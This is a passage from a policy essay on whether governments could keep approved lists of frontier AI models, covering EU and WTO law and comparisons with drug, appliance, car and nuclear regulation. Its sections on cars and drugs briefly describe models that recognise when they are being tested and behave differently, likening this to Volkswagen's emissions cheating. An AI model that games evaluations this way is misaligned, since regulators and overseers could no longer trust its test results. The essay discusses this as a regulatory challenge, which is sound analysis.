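- The state gives reasons for a refusal, and the applicant can challenge it in court.
- The state refuses a species only if keeping it poses a genuine risk to the interests that the list protects.
- No measure that obstructs trade less would protect those interests equally well.

The court left the Belgian judges to decide whether the decree met these conditions. Belgium set a new list the following year in SPF Santé publique's *Arrêté royal fixant la liste des mammifères* (2009). Eleven member states now have such a list for pets or are developing one, according to The Brussels Times' *Time to round up loopholes in EU pet keeping laws*, an article in favour of an EU-wide list.

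### When the science is uncertain

An earlier case about food shows what counts as a genuine risk. Denmark used to refuse foods with added vitamins unless its population needed the extra nutrients. In *Commission v Denmark* (2003), the court held that a food isn't dangerous just because people don't need what has been added to it. Denmark had to assess how likely each added nutrient was to cause harm, and how serious the harm would be. By the same reasoning, a state couldn't refuse to list Heron just because the models already on its list do the same work.

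*Greenham and Abel* (2004) arose after France prosecuted two men for selling a food supplement containing coenzyme Q10. The supplement was lawful in other member states, but France had not authorised the ingredient. The court accepted that a state may require authorisation before sale, but only if the procedure is accessible and reasonably quick, applicants can go to court, and any refusal is based on a genuine risk to health.

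Under the precautionary principle, as the court applies it, a state may restrict a product before the science is certain. Officials first identify the possible harm and then assess the risk as fully as they can, using the most reliable data and the latest international research. If the results are inconclusive, they may still act where real harm remains likely should the risk materialise, but they may not rely on a purely hypothetical danger.

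In Europe, a government that wanted to keep Heron off the market could use the experts' disagreement about its safeguards to justify a refusal, provided officials had first assessed the model thoroughly. In an American court, the same disagreement would weaken the government's case if it had to prove the danger.

A closed list also bars models that nobody has assessed, and the European cases are less clear about those. An EU directive of 2002 banned food supplements containing vitamins or minerals that were not on its approved lists. Manufacturers argued that a list of banned substances would have been enough. The court replied that such a list could let companies use a substance that no scientist had assessed for safety (Mondaq, 2005). It upheld the ban in *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Alliance for Natural Health and others* (2005), even though its adviser, Advocate General Geelhoed,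 had found the procedure for getting listed too opaque to be lawful. The court instead interpreted the directive as including the usual guarantees, among them a decision within a reasonable time and refusal only after a full risk assessment.

In 2018, a Dutch judge was stricter about a national list of pets. The judge found that a ban on species could obstruct free movement when officials had not yet assessed them and had put the assessment on hold. The government then temporarily exempted those species, according to the official gazette (Staatscourant, 2018). The two rulings are compatible if a state may ban something before assessing it only while the assessment is actually under way. A state could then hold back Heron for the weeks that testers need, but having hired too few testers wouldn't justify delaying the model indefinitely.

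A negative list is less restrictive than a positive list, and a state must use one if it would work as well. It would probably work as well where the dangerous products are few and already known, where new ones seldom appear, or where officials can withdraw a product before it does much damage. Ordinary chatbots far below the frontier fit this description fairly well. The case for a positive list is strongest for frontier models with open weights. The developer of a hosted frontier model could argue that emergency orders are a less restrictive measure, as it could in an American court.

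### The Dutch pet list

The Netherlands has spent more than a decade trying to meet the *Andibel* conditions. It began assessing mammals in 2014 and published its first list in January 2015. In 2017 the appeal tribunal for trade and industry found the method unsound, according to the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken* (2017). One expert committee included representatives of interested groups, so the tribunal did not consider it independent. A second committee had not explained its reasoning clearly enough, and the government had not properly checked how the experts reached their advice. The government abandoned an already drafted second list because it relied on the same method.

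The current list dates from April 2024. On 28 May 2026 the tribunal upheld the method used to compile it as scientifically sound and consistent with *Andibel*, but told the government to decide again on twelve species, including the dromedary and the chinchilla (Erkens, 2026, in *Antwoorden op de Kamervragen over de uitspraak van het College van Beroep*). A member of parliament who questioned the ruling counted 314 decisions behind the list, so by that count the ruling left about 96% of them in place.

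The 2017 ruling raises two problems for a list of AI models. A panel that included developers' employees would probably not count as independent, even though those employees know the most about the models. The tribunal also struck down a rule that made applicants supply the scientific evidence for listing a species, because it read the European cases as placing that duty on the state. The American sponsors of the SAFE AI Act instead want developers to show that their models are safe. A European state could perhaps require developers to hand over data and give testers access, as long as its own experts carried out the assessment.

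Dutch officials also had an advantage that AI testers lack, since a chinchilla in 2026 is much the same as a chinchilla in 2014.

### Private certifiers

EU law can apply to a list even if a private body runs it and no statute bans unlisted products. Fra.bo, an Italian company, made copper fittings for water pipes. The German certifier DVGW withdrew the fittings' certificate after the company did not provide a result for a new 3,000-hour test. German law allowed uncertified fittings, but it presumed that certified ones met its requirements, and nearly all German buyers insisted on the certificate.

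In *Case C‑171/11, Fra.bo SpA* (2012), the court held that the rules on free movement applied to DVGW, a private certifier, because it controlled entry to the German market in practice. They applied even though Germany neither funded DVGW nor had decisive influence over its certification work. European Law Blog's *Case C-171/11 Horizontal Effect of Article 34 TFEU* (2012) notes that the court said little about how a private certifier could justify a restriction.

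Suppose a member state's law presumed that any model certified by a certain laboratory was safe, and insurers refused to cover companies that used other models. The laboratory's list of certified models would formally be advisory, but after *Fra.bo* a developer left off it could challenge the laboratory much as it would challenge a ministry. The argument for applying the ruling would be weaker if several certifiers competed and users readily bought uncertified models.

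A compulsory mark can be unlawful if it gives buyers too little information. Belgium once required makers of fortified food to print a notification number on the packet. Just Food's *ECJ orders Belgium to scrap food labelling regulations* reports that the European Court of Justice ruled against this because the number showed only that the maker had notified the inspectors, and gave no information about the nutrients or any inspection. A rule requiring chatbots to display only a listing number could be unlawful for the same reason.

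### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires certification for some uses of AI but doesn't require approval before frontier models are released. The systems it classes as *high-risk* include software for hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and border control, as well as AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

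For most of the listed uses, the provider does this check itself and signs a declaration, which is first-party assessment in ISO/IEC terms. Third-party assessment is done by *notified bodies*, organisations a national authority has designated as competent. TÜV Rheinland was acting as one when it certified PIP's quality system. The Act requires a notified body for some biometric systems, mainly where the provider hasn't fully applied the EU's harmonised standards, and for products whose own safety laws already require outside assessment.

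The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

Heron is a general-purpose model large enough for the Act to presume systemic risk, so it would fall under separate rules. Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, protect it from theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, but can release Heron without waiting for a reply. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk. Heron would appear on it because of its abilities and would remain lawful to sell, so the list is neither a positive nor a negative list.

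The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Article 93 of the *EU AI Act* lets it ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may ask a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal doesn't repeat that condition, and requires only that the step be necessary and appropriate.

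The Act calls these measures "requests", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, prefers to begin with technical discussions, according to the Commission's guidance. If a developer offers to fix a problem during a formal dialogue, the Commission can make the offer binding. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition law, where companies settle investigations in much the same way.

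The EU's current system is closer to the July FRONTIER Act than to a closed list, since a model may be sold until officials act against it. The EU could switch to a closed list by passing new legislation. *Alliance for Natural Health* suggests that such a law could survive a legal challenge, because the Court of Justice gives the EU's legislators wide discretion over complex risks. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects free expression and the freedom to run a business, but allows necessary and proportionate limits on both.

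### Whether one country could keep its own list

A single member state would have much more trouble. According to its preamble, the AI Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act itself allows it. A ban on selling Heron would also ban every system built on it, which weakens the possible reply that the preamble mentions AI systems and not models. The Act also gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

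The e-commerce directive of 2000 is a further obstacle for hosted models, because it forbids member states to make online service providers seek authorisation before they start. In *Google Ireland* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a state may not impose general duties on online platforms based in another member state. Several American developers serve European customers through Irish companies, so a French or German list might not bind them.

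National security remains each state's responsibility, so a government could keep a list of approved models for its armed forces and intelligence services. It could also set safety conditions for its other purchases, if it accepted equivalent evidence from other countries. Neither measure would stop private companies from using unlisted models.

Even without these obstacles, a national list would have to meet the *Andibel* conditions. Those conditions apply most directly to goods, and a hosted model is probably a service. The difference may not matter much, because the court set similar conditions for a service when France restricted who could artificially inseminate cattle. According to Lexploria's summary, prior authorisation had to be based on objective criteria known in advance.

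| Condition | What it would mean for a list of AI models | Could a state meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective criteria | The same published tests and pass marks for domestic and foreign developers | Yes |
| An accessible procedure | Any developer can apply, including a small one or a group that publishes open weights | Yes, if fees are low |
| A reasonable time | A decision before the model is out of date | Only with enough testers |
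| Reasons and judicial review | An explanation that a judge can check without exposing dangerous details | Mostly |
| A genuine risk | Evidence that the refused model could do serious harm | Often not |
| No milder measure would do | Proof that emergency powers or required safeguards would fail | More easily for open weights than for hosted models |

The requirement of a genuine risk would be the hardest to meet, because a model can fail a test without being dangerous. In the earlier invented example, this was true of more than half of the refused models. Precaution would justify refusing some such models, but the state would have to assess each one separately and show how it might cause harm and why the evidence remained uncertain. A failed score would not be enough unless research tied it to a real danger.

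Delay would be almost as serious a problem. A member state normally has to notify the Commission of draft technical rules and then wait three months before adopting them. The Dutch pet list went through this procedure, and the Commission's notification site carries the Dutch Government Gazette's *Decree on the list of pets and animals kept for hobby purposes* (2024). If a change to the AI tests counted as a new technical rule, the state would have to wait three months for each update or show that the matter was urgent. It couldn't save time by skipping notification, because national courts cannot enforce a technical rule that the government failed to notify.

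A state would also have to take account of assessments done in other member states. In *Commission v Belgium* (2009), the court ruled against Belgium for making traders re-mark captive-bred birds that they had lawfully sold in other member states. Likewise, a tester in Brussels could not simply ignore a sound assessment of Heron from Paris.

Weak enforcement may also be a legal problem, because a measure that doesn't achieve its aim can't be proportionate. Aguayo and Carpenter (2025) find in *A single list for the single market* that differences between national pet lists seriously undermine all of them, since people can easily take a banned animal across a border. Downloaded model weights would be even easier to move. These weaknesses favour one European list over 27 national ones.

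### World trade rules

A list that satisfied EU or American law could still violate a government's promises to its trading partners. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers mandatory product standards and the procedures for checking that products meet them. A standard may not treat foreign products worse than similar domestic ones, or restrict trade more than a legitimate aim requires. Legitimate aims include national security and human safety. Governments should also base their rules on suitable international standards where these exist, and carry out checks as quickly as possible.

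A list based on safety therefore starts from a good legal position. AAP and Eurogroup for Animals' *EU Positive List* (2023), a campaign paper, argues similarly that a European pet list based on animal welfare would very probably avoid trouble at the WTO. But much depends on how officials run the approval procedure. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had unduly delayed approving genetically modified crops, after approving none for several years. That case arose under a separate agreement on food and plant safety, but a government that left foreign AI models waiting could expect a similar complaint.

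A rule can also discriminate without mentioning nationality. If every applicant had to show its model and training methods to the NSA, American developers might agree, but a Chinese developer probably couldn't. The United States would then rely on the WTO's exceptions for essential security. It maintains that each country may judge for itself whether those exceptions apply, but a WTO panel rejected that view in 2019 in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine.

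The technical-barriers agreement may not apply to hosted models. It covers products, which trade lawyers generally take to mean goods. A robot with Heron installed is clearly a good. A customer who sends questions to Heron on a foreign server is buying a service, and services fall under another agreement, the GATS. Weights downloaded from abroad do not fit neatly into either category, and WTO members have discussed how to classify digital products since 1998 without agreeing. Different rules could therefore apply to the same list, depending on how Heron reached its users.

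Under the GATS, a government's duty to open its market depends largely on which sectors it has promised to open. The United States and the EU both made broad promises on computer services in the 1990s, using a classification that predates chatbots. A complaining country would therefore have to show that running a language model falls within one of the listed services, such as data processing.

The nearest precedent is a complaint by Antigua about American bans on online gambling. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body held that the United States had promised to open this market, perhaps without intending to, and that a complete ban on remote supply broke the promise. It accepted that protecting public morals could justify such a ban, but the United States still lost because it had not shown that it applied the ban equally to American companies offering remote bets on horse races. A closed list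 that exempted domestic developers would face the same objection.

Heron's developer could not bring a case like this, since only governments can complain to the WTO. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses before a panel can therefore usually stall the case by appealing. Even a final ruling doesn't strike down a national law. The United States kept its restrictions even after Antigua won the right to retaliate by up to $21 million a year.

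## Where the comparison with drugs, appliances and cars holds and fails

Supporters of pre-release certification usually point to products that governments already check before sale, and rarely to trade law. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology this way and should do the same for the most powerful AI models. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* takes the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as its example, and *Certified Safe* bases most of its design on aircraft approval.

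These arguments share a form:

1. Some products can kill people who can't judge the danger for themselves.
2. Governments require independent approval of those products before sale, and this has kept people safe.
3. Frontier models could also kill people who can't judge the danger.
4. Governments should therefore require independent approval of frontier models before release.

The comparison supports certifying AI models before release only if approval worked elsewhere for reasons that also apply to AI. Supporters' descriptions of the older schemes also need checking, because they are sometimes inaccurate. American car makers, for instance, certify the crash safety of new models themselves, without needing government approval, and officials later buy some cars from dealers to test them.

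*Certified Safe* reports that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and the proposal's publication in 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. A collision near Washington in January 2025 killed another 67 people. The record is still remarkable, but it excludes the 346 people killed abroad in two crashes of the 737 MAX, which American officials had certified. Pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also explain much of this record.

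### Electrical appliances

In 1894 the engineer William Merrill opened a laboratory in Chicago to test electrical equipment, which was then new and often started fires. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). According to UL's *Our History*, Merrill began above a fire patrol station with two employees, $350 of equipment and money from two regional organisations of fire insurers. Insurers wanted honest tests because they paid when a building burned down.

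Manufacturers now pay for the tests, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, supervises the laboratories. American employers may use most electrical equipment only if a laboratory that OSHA recognises has approved it. According to OSHA's *Certification of Workplace Products by Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories* (2010), the laboratory tests a sample against a published standard, inspects the factory, and lets the manufacturer put the laboratory's mark on every unit. Its inspectors keep returning to check that the factory still makes the same product. The regulation, eCFR's *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory*, requires laboratories to be completely independent of manufacturers and sellers, and limits each recognition to five years.

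Hair dryers show how well product testing can work. In the early 1980s, dryers that fell into water electrocuted well over a dozen Americans a year. UL's standard began to require protection against this in 1987. After UL tightened the requirement in 1991, deaths fell to no more than about two a year. The deaths were easy to count, everyone understood the cause, and a plug that cuts off the current prevented them.

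There is less evidence for compulsory testing in general. In 2008 the European Commission asked OSHA to accept manufacturers' own declarations for some electrical products, as the EU does. OSHA's *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010) explains that the agency refused because nobody had supplied valid statistics on injuries under the European system, and because its own analysis of that system gave it no assurance that workers would be well protected. OSHA did not compare injury rates under the two systems.

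BMTA's *Consumer Goods in the EU* reports that 85 of 120 electrical products bought in seven EU countries failed to meet the relevant standards. The study was published by the TIC Council, a trade association of testing companies that would gain from compulsory testing. The figure doesn't show how many of the 85 products were likely to hurt anyone.

Sample testing suits frontier models better than hair dryers in one respect, because all copies of a weights file are identical, while individual dryers vary. But UL tests against settled standards, which engineers wrote after years of fires and shocks. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophe claims that testers could use to judge which faults matter most. The American rule on changes would also be very hard on developers, because any later change to an approved product's features or design voids the approval. A weekly filter update could therefore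 remove Heron from the list every week.

### Drugs

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) and its accompanying material explain that a company must send the FDA its study design, animal data and proof of ethical approval before it can test a new drug on people. Human trials then usually run in three phases. The first tests whether the drug is safe enough to continue in a few dozen volunteers, the second looks for the right dose in a few hundred patients, and the third compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands more. Before the third phase, the company and the FDA agree on what the trial will measure, such as the number of heart attacks within two years. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market.

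Such trials work because the drug has a defined use. The company seeks approval for a stated disease, dose and group of patients, and the measured endpoint shows whether the drug helps them. A tumour's response to a drug also doesn't depend on whether the drug is being tested, whereas a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

The best-known success of drug review is keeping thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, off the American market. Under a 1938 law, a drug was approved by default if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. *Certified Safe* puts the number of affected American births at 17, some of them because the company had already given samples to doctors. In 1962 Congress ended approval by default, gave the FDA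 180 days to review an application and required evidence that a drug works. The American AI Security Act would allow approval by default for AI models, as the 1938 law did for drugs, with a deadline of at most 60 days.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the 1962 law had done more harm than good. The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year to about 16. Peltzman estimated that the law hurt patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions would have, mainly because useful drugs never appeared.

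Peltzman's estimate probably overstates the harm the law did. A 1978 study by Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had not adopted the same rules. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. On those figures, American regulation roughly doubled the research cost of each new drug, and other factors account for the rest of the increase. The law also had benefits that a count of new drugs does not measure. Experts who reviewed the medicines approved between 1938 and 1962 found about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective.

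Review times depend partly on funding. *Certified Safe* reports that the median review of a new drug took 32.5 months in 1980 and 11 months in 2022. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that fees pay for 65% of the agency's work and warns that this gives companies leverage, because the FDA has to report to them on how it used the money and whether it met its deadlines. Even 11 months would be far too long for a frontier model, because newer models would have replaced it by then.

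Drug approval can miss serious harms. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and about 20 million Americans took it before a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004. FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Researchers eventually detected the harm by counting heart attacks in patients who took Vioxx and in similar patients who did not. Nobody can yet make that kind of comparison for an AI catastrophe that has never happened.

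### Whether the approval gate belongs at the model

Two research organisations have studied the FDA as an example for AI regulation and disagree about what an AI regulator should approve. The AI Now Institute thinks drug-style approval suits finished applications best. An agency can check whether a program that reads X-rays finds tumours, but it can't list in advance everything that might go wrong with the general model underneath. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), based on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts, agrees that FDA reviews depend on products having narrow uses. It still recommends requiring approval for the general model, because a fault there can spread to every product built on it. High-risk uses would need a further approval.

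Whether a regulator should test the model or the product built on it depends on the harm. A model that gets drug doses wrong is dangerous in a clinic but mostly harmless in a program that writes menus, so a regulator learns more by testing the clinic's product. Help with a biological weapon is dangerous in any application, and a short list of catastrophic abilities is much easier to test for than every possible use. The comparison with drugs therefore supports testing models for a fixed list of a few severe dangers better than it supports a general finding that a model is safe. Even narrow applications may need checks after release. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* argues that AI medical devices can produce unpredictable results that reviewers won't see before sale.

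Defenders of approval reply that drug science was also immature when regulation began. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, whose argument the AI Now Institute adopts, thinks people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?* adds that the FDA built its own expertise by dealing with companies when they sought approval. The dates support them, since Congress required evidence of safety in 1938, ten years before the British trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis that many historians call the first modern randomised trial.

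The history of drug regulation gives a good reason to start testing AI models now, but a weaker one to bar every model that isn't on an approved list. When Congress required safety tests for new drugs in 1938, chemists could already detect a poison like the one in Elixir Sulfanilamide, whose maker had checked only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. Congress didn't require the FDA's explicit approval until 1962, after researchers had learned to run controlled trials. An AI law that followed this history would begin with mandatory tests and a power to stop obvious dangers, and would bar unapproved models only once the tests had improved. Supporters of an approved list can fairly object that the world may not have 24 years to wait, and that the delay left millions of Americans taking drugs that didn't work.

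### Cars

Crash-test ratings can save lives without a closed list. A US government agency and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, crash new cars and publish the results. Buyers may choose a poorly rated car if it meets the legal minimum. The IIHS has found that drivers of cars rated "good" in one of its frontal tests are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". Safer drivers may prefer safer cars, which could explain part of the difference. But the United States has about 40,000 road deaths a year, enough for researchers to check whether better ratings go with fewer deaths and change tests that don't predict them.

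Manufacturers also design for the test. In 2012 the IIHS introduced a harder crash test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Three of the first 11 cars earned one of the two best grades, and manufacturers quickly strengthened their designs. In 2016 the institute took seven small SUVs that had done well in this test and repeated it on the passenger's side. Only one would have earned a "good" rating. The other manufacturers had improved the side that the IIHS measured, and the institute responded by rating the passenger's side as well.

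American emissions rules, unlike crash rules, require a government certificate before a car can be sold. From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The company eventually admitted installing such software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

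Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Regulators then repeated the tests and asked Volkswagen to explain. The company gave false explanations for more than a year, and admitted the truth in September 2015 only after officials had refused to certify its 2016 diesel models. Regulators had missed the fraud when they certified the earlier cars, but their power to withhold the next certificate helped to end it. This is one of the better arguments for letting an AI regulator block releases, since a developer that needs approval for its next model can't ignore questions about the last one.

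Since 2017, European law has required new types of car to pass an emissions test on public roads as well as in the laboratory, with an allowance for measurement error. Defenders of AI certification can likewise propose comparing how models behave in tests and in use, to address the problem of models that recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's researchers have already made this comparison using anonymised programming sessions.

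Observing the product in ordinary use, which exposed Volkswagen, would work only in part for AI models. Volkswagen's cars polluted too much on nearly every drive, so a few trips were enough to reveal the problem. A model that does something catastrophic once in a million uses would probably pass a week of observation. Before release, the tester can also observe only use by the developer and a few early customers. And Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deceptive instructions on purpose, so an inspector with the engine software could in principle find them. A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and its weights contain no written instruction for an inspector to find.

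### Certified health-record software

The closest existing scheme covers the software doctors use to keep patients' records. In 2009 Congress offered hospitals and doctors money for adopting certified products, and the payments came to more than $35 billion. Accredited bodies test each product against government criteria, and the government publishes a list of those that pass. Uncertified software is legal, but its users didn't get the payments.

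The payments changed what hospitals bought. Only about 9% of American hospitals had even a basic electronic record system in 2008, but about 84% did by 2015. A 2017 study by Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared hospitals that qualified for the payments with hospitals that did not. Once the programme began, adoption rose by 14.2 percentage points a year in the first group and 3.3 points in the second. This supports the premise that a list can steer users without a ban, although a subsidy would not persuade criminals to give up a dangerous model.

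A certificate was worth a great deal to health-records software companies, and eClinicalWorks, one of the largest, allegedly cheated to get one. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the software was supposed to find any drug's standard code in a complete database, but the company typed in only the 16 codes that the test required. The government also alleged that the software sometimes failed to check reliably for dangerous combinations of drugs. A technician working for New York City brought the case as a whistleblower and received about $30 million. The company settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Another vendor, Greenway Health, paid $57.25 million in 2019 to settle similar claims. In RACmonitor's *eClinicalWorks $155 Million Settlement*, a health-software consultant compares the conduct to Volkswagen's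 cheating on emissions tests.

Drawing the test codes at random would have prevented this trick. If the database had 10,000 codes, software programmed with 16 of them would have had a 0.16% chance of answering each question correctly. Testers of AI models can use the same method for known kinds of request, but while the drug codes form a complete list to sample from, nobody has a complete list of the ways to ask Heron for attack code.

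The settlement required eClinicalWorks to pay an outside organisation to examine its quality controls for five years, and to let customers move to another vendor without penalty. Both terms would also be appropriate for an AI developer that had cheated. The second matters for any approved list, because a hospital that can't easily replace a product will press the authority not to delist it.

### Five conditions and how far a model meets them

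| Condition | An older scheme that relies on it | A frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| The product stays the same | Every approved hair dryer leaves the factory with the same plug | Only a downloaded copy that its user leaves unchanged |
| Its use is known | A drug's label names the disease, the dose and the patients | Yes for a finished application, no for the general model |
| Harm falls mainly on the buyer | People in a badly designed car are the likeliest to die in it | Yes for bad advice, no for attacks on other people |
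| Failures are frequent enough to count | Tens of thousands of fatal crashes each year | Yes for everyday errors, no for catastrophes |
| Somebody controls distribution physically | Inspectors could collect the bottles of Elixir Sulfanilamide | Roughly yes for a hosted model, no for open weights |

Some of the older products don't meet all five conditions either. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for diseases it wasn't approved to treat, and around a fifth of American prescriptions have been for such uses. But a doctor knows the patient and can stop the treatment. The AI Now Institute points out that doctors and insurers provide a further safeguard when the FDA makes a mistake, and that AI has no equivalent profession with a duty to the people affected.

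The condition about buyers seems to matter more than supporters of the comparison usually admit. Someone who gets a shock from a dryer complains, and a software user in New York noticed the faults in eClinicalWorks' product. But Volkswagen's customers liked their cars, and the pollution harmed strangers, who couldn't have traced it to any particular vehicle. The deception lasted about six years. A criminal who gets attack code from Heron will not report the fault. The AI Now Institute distinguishes the users of an AI system from the people it is used on, such as job applicants, and notes that those people may not know about it. An AI regulator would therefore have to look for much of the evidence itself that customers bring to other regulators.

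Supporters can use these differences to argue for stricter rules. If nobody can count catastrophes in advance or recall a downloaded model, waiting for accidents is a worse policy for AI than it was for hair dryers. This justifies some control before release, but the same differences also make a certificate less reliable. The record of older schemes is therefore poor evidence that certifying models would work equally well.

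### Dangerous pathogens and nuclear plants

Governments already restrict some things whose worst accidents are rare but enormous and mostly harm strangers. American laboratories must register before holding any of several dozen listed germs and toxins, including anthrax and Ebola. The FBI screens anyone who will have access to them, and officials inspect the laboratories. Only about 230 organisations are registered.

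This scheme lists what is dangerous and licenses the people who may hold it, without certifying that anything is safe. For AI, that would mean testing every model above some level of computing power and restricting those that showed a catastrophic ability. Testers would need to show that a model can do something dangerous, which their methods can often establish, rather than that it can't. A model with a hidden dangerous ability could still reach the public, as it could under a closed list. An untested model would stay unreleased only if the law also required a test before release.

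Licensing those who hold dangerous pathogens can also fail. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist with authorised access at an army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that another army laboratory had, over a period of years, sent nearly 200 laboratories live anthrax that it believed was dead. Controlling samples also matters less once people can make their own. For about $100,000, Canadian researchers built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail. Cheaper training would weaken restrictions on AI models in the same way.

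Nuclear regulators have long dealt with accidents too rare to predict from past counts. They estimate how often each pump, valve and power supply fails, then calculate which combinations of failures would melt the reactor core. The American target is no more than about one core melt per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed five cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide so far, or one in about 4,000. Many of those reactors had older designs or looser rules, but the figures suggest that such calculations can be too optimistic even for machines whose parts are well understood. Heron has no separate parts with known failure rates, so its testers couldn't yet do this kind of calculation.

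Other nuclear practices would be easier to copy. The US regulator keeps inspectors permanently at each plant, much as the SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside AI companies. Nuclear regulation also takes a lot of people. The Ada Lovelace Institute put the British nuclear regulator's staff at around 700 and its revenue at about £90 million. Sexton gives CAISI's budget as $15 million and asks Congress for at least $100 million a year.

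The record of nuclear approval should worry supporters of a closed list. NuScale, an American company, spent about $500 million to get one small reactor design certified in 2023, six years after applying. *Certified Safe* accepts that approval has held back nuclear power but says the extent is unclear. No radiation release from an American commercial plant is known to have killed a member of the public. But utilities that might have built reactors burned more coal and gas, and air pollution from those fuels has killed many people.

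A hosted model is like a nuclear plant in that the public uses what it produces without having access to the machinery. Good security at the developer, limits on staff access and inspectors on site would protect the weights from theft and reduce the risk of another escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach. Unlike electricity, however, Heron's answers can be more dangerous in a criminal's hands than in anyone else's. For models with a catastrophic ability, a regime would therefore also need something like the pathogen rules, with known customers, a legitimate purpose for each and no open weights.

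Everyone else would get a weaker model, or the same one behind strict filters, much as Anthropic offered Mythos to a few organisations and Fable to the public. The rules on anthrax burden hardly anyone because very few people have a use for it. Far more people and organisations could use Heron's skill with software flaws, including programmers at small companies, volunteers who maintain free software and hospitals with one overworked technician. A licensing office used to dealing with about 230 laboratories would have to decide on thousands of such applicants. Those it turned away would still have to defend themselves against attackers who had found a comparable model elsewhere.
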